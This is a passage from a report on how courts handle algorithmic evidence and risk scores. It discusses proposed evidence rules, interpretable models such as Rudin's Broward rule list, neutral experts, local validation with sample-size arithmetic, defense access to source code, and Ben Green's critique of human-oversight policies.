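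A broad definition of "machine-generated evidence" would cover evidence that courts already admit routinely. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth proposed replacing the term with "computer-generated conclusions". That wording would cover a program's output identifying the man in a video as the defendant, but not the video itself.

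Critics also worry that a party might have to hire an expert to defend or attack a complex system, which would favor whoever has more money. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that hearings will depend on error rates, training data and validation studies, which vendors are often reluctant to disclose. Courts could then exclude a product from evidence if its vendor withholds this information, which would give companies a reason to be more open.

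Even so, the rule would require judges to assess error rates, which few state judges clearly understood in 2001, and they might have to do it without an expert to question.

Rule 707 also would not have helped Owen or Eric Loomis, because the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to most bail and sentencing decisions, and state courts have their own rules. In criminal cases, the rule would matter mainly at trial, but an analyst usually presents DNA results there, so Rule 702 already applies.

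### Models simple enough to follow

Courts could refuse to use complicated models rather than teach people to understand them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She wants developers to use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output.

Her objection to explaining a complex model afterwards is partly logical. If an explanation always gave the same answer as the model, it would be a simpler model that works equally well, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model in only 90% of cases, it describes the model wrongly for one defendant in ten, and defendants cannot tell whether their own explanation is wrong.

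Rudin and her colleagues used a computer to search for a short list of rules that predicts rearrest within two years. Applied to defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
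4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). A formula using only age and number of prior convictions was right about 67% of the time for some 7,000 Broward County defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. This is good evidence that secrecy and complexity add very little accuracy when the data consist of a few facts about each person. The simple formulas are still wrong for about one person in three, so matching COMPAS is not evidence that they are good.

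Anyone can apply the rule list to Owen in a few seconds without any mathematics, but they need to know whether the developers counted pending charges as prior offenses. Owen is 21 and has one conviction and one pending charge. If the pending charge counts, he has two prior offenses, and the second rule predicts an arrest. If it does not, he reaches the last line, which predicts no arrest.

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Brandon Garrett and Rudin extend the technical argument to the law, arguing that the government should have to justify using any model that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot fully understand. Criminal records contain many errors, and people can trace an error's effect more easily if they can see the calculation. If Glenn Rodríguez had been able to see it, he would not have needed other prisoners' forms to find out how question 19 affected his score.

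An interpretable model removes the mismatch between computation and human reasoning, and it also removes secrecy if its owner publishes it. Most existing risk scores could meet this standard with little loss. But nobody has yet built a language model that writes a useful summary of a trial transcript and also lets a reader follow every step, so a rule strictly requiring interpretability would effectively ban such tools in criminal cases. Courts could reasonably accept that ban for decisions about release or punishment, while still allowing transcription software whose output a clerk can check against the recording.

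A simple model can still be a bad one. The PSA met most of Rudin's criteria, but its failure-to-appear score ranked Native American defendants in Pennington County backwards. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights made people worse at noticing its mistakes. The Broward rules count every man aged 18 to 20 as a likely offender without explaining why. A judge who uses an interpretable model needs very little mathematical knowledge but still needs to know as much about evaluation as one who uses an opaque model.

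### A neutral expert for the court

Judges can also draw on outside knowledge by appointing an expert who works for neither side, as Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows. In the 1990s, Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence on whether the implants caused disease throughout the body. They reported in 1998 that the research did not support such a link.

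The remedy mainly addresses technical illiteracy. It can also address secrecy, because a company may object less to a neutral expert inspecting its code under a confidentiality order. But a neutral expert cannot see why a language model produced a particular sentence any better than other experts can.

Judges seldom use this power. In *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), a survey for the Federal Judicial Center, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about a fifth of the responding federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert under the rule. Judges said they reserved appointments for unusual cases and did not want to interfere with how the parties presented their cases. The survey predates every tool discussed here, so it is better evidence of why judges hesitate to appoint experts than of how often they do so now.

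The same survey found that courts almost always decided in line with the appointed expert's advice. That could mean that the experts were right, or that judges were simply relying on one neutral witness instead of two partisan ones. Hardwig would see nothing wrong with such reliance if the judge had good reasons to trust the expert, but the judge would still have to choose the right kind of expert, ask a useful question and recognise when the answer goes beyond the evidence.

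Appointing an expert for each bail hearing would be too expensive. A state supreme court could instead appoint a panel to examine a tool once and publish the results for every judge and defender. Wisconsin's justices, who said they could not evaluate the research on COMPAS, could have consulted such a panel's findings.

### Testing a tool before anyone relies on it

A panel of this kind would mostly carry out independent validation, in which researchers with no stake in a tool test it. They do not need to see inside the tool, so this works for models that are secret or too complex to follow. The court learns how often the tool is wrong, but the tool remains opaque, so Owen still does not learn why it gave him a 4.

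The Pennington County study is strong evidence that validation can find failures that no points table would show. Forensic science also provides evidence of this. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed forensic methods, including software that analyzes DNA mixtures. It noted that developers had run many of the published tests themselves and called for more independent studies. It considered the leading programs reliable only within limits, such as when a sample came from at most three people and the person of interest had contributed at least a fifth of the DNA. A lawyer who knows those limits can challenge a result outside them without reading any code. Developers have since published tests on more complex samples, so she should also look for later studies.

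Local validation needs enough cases. If n people with a given score have a true appearance rate of p, the observed rate will usually fall within this margin of it:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a small county releases 200 defendants a year, spread evenly over six scores and two groups. After a year it has about 17 people in each combination. With an appearance rate of 63%, the margin of error is 23 percentage points, so the county could not tell 63% from the 73% in the California template. To bring the margin down to 10 points, the county would need about 90 people in each combination, or more than five years of cases.

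The county may not have to wait, because the PSA needs only court records. Researchers could score people whom the court released in the past and compare the scores with what happened after release. Five years of old files would give a margin of about 10 points before any judge saw a score. This would not work for a tool that depends on an interview, because nobody asked past defendants the questions.

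EU law lets providers of AI systems for courts assess their own compliance and does not require independent tests. The same is true for most high-risk systems on the Act's list. Only biometric systems on that list can need assessment by an outside body, and the Omnibus reflects this in the new categories in which such bodies can specialise.

Judges need to know less for validation than for the other remedies, but they still need to know enough about evaluation to question a study. Officials need to know more, because they must decide how to respond to a disappointing result.

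### Opening code and data to the defense

A right of access deals directly with secrecy. In 2019, Idaho adopted one of the clearest such laws. It lets the public inspect the data and records that developers used to build and validate a pretrial tool, and it bars developers from citing trade secrets to block a defendant's request. Defendants can also review the calculations behind their own scores.

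Ontario's civil courts may soon take a similar approach. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that a committee has sent proposed rules to the province's attorney general. Parties who rely on AI-generated evidence would have to disclose the system and prompts they used, and how the system's developers trained it, though a lawyer who bought access to a commercial language model may know little about its training. The rules would not apply in criminal cases.

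The best evidence for giving the defense access to source code comes from New York City, where a judge let defense experts examine the code behind the city's DNA program and they found an undisclosed function. One discovery does not show how often such faults occur, but a fault in widely used software can affect thousands of people.

Access requires the most specialised knowledge of all these remedies, although not from the defendant. Someone has to read the code, understand the statistics and explain the result to a lawyer. A right to inspect 100,000 lines of code is of little use to a public defender who has minutes for each client and no money for experts. If the tool is a points table like the PSA, the lawyer can do this work herself.

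Article 77 of the EU's AI Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about high-risk systems when they need it for their work. An equality body could use the documentation to look for patterns across thousands of defendants.

### When oversight protects the tool

The strongest criticism of rules like Article 14 comes from Ben Green, whose experiments on risk scores appear earlier in this report. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. Some prohibit decisions made without a human, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some require the human's involvement to be meaningful.

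Green argues that the evidence shows people are generally unable to do what these policies assume they can, such as spot errors and correct for bias. He also argues that the policies can do harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can point to the human in charge as a safeguard, so the public accepts a tool it might otherwise reject. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who failed to override the tool.

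*Loomis* fits this description fairly well, because the court relied on warnings and the judge's discretion to make a secret score acceptable. Later experiments, such as the one with doctors trained in AI in Pakistan, have not removed Green's concern.

He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the justification. The agency could not list judges' oversight as a safeguard unless a study showed that judges can correct the tool's errors.

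A defender of training can accept most of this and still argue that someone has to notice what the review missed. A tool can pass every test and fail later because a database stops updating, a statute changes or a county's population differs from the sample. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a software fault had distorted, and no advance review could have predicted that fault. Green's critique of oversight as a substitute for testing is less convincing when oversight is added to testing.

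How well users can spot a tool's failures depends on the kind of failure and on whether they learn what happened afterwards. In Pennington County, 84.2% of white defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score came to court, compared with 43.3% of Native American defendants with the same score. A judge who decides one case at a time won't notice this gap, but she could keep a list of the next 20 Native American defendants she released with that score. If the score worked for them as it did for white defendants, she would expect about 17 to appear. At the actual rate, about nine would. If the true rate were 84%, a result that low would occur less than once in 1,000 such lists, so even 20 cases would justify a call to the people who run the tool.

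The calculation favors trained users, but only under conditions that a course cannot create. The judge has to know the expected rate, which requires a published figure and knowledge of evaluation. The court has to tell her which defendants appeared. Somebody also has to act on her judgment, which did not happen for Rodríguez, who got no new score even after a staff member agreed with him.
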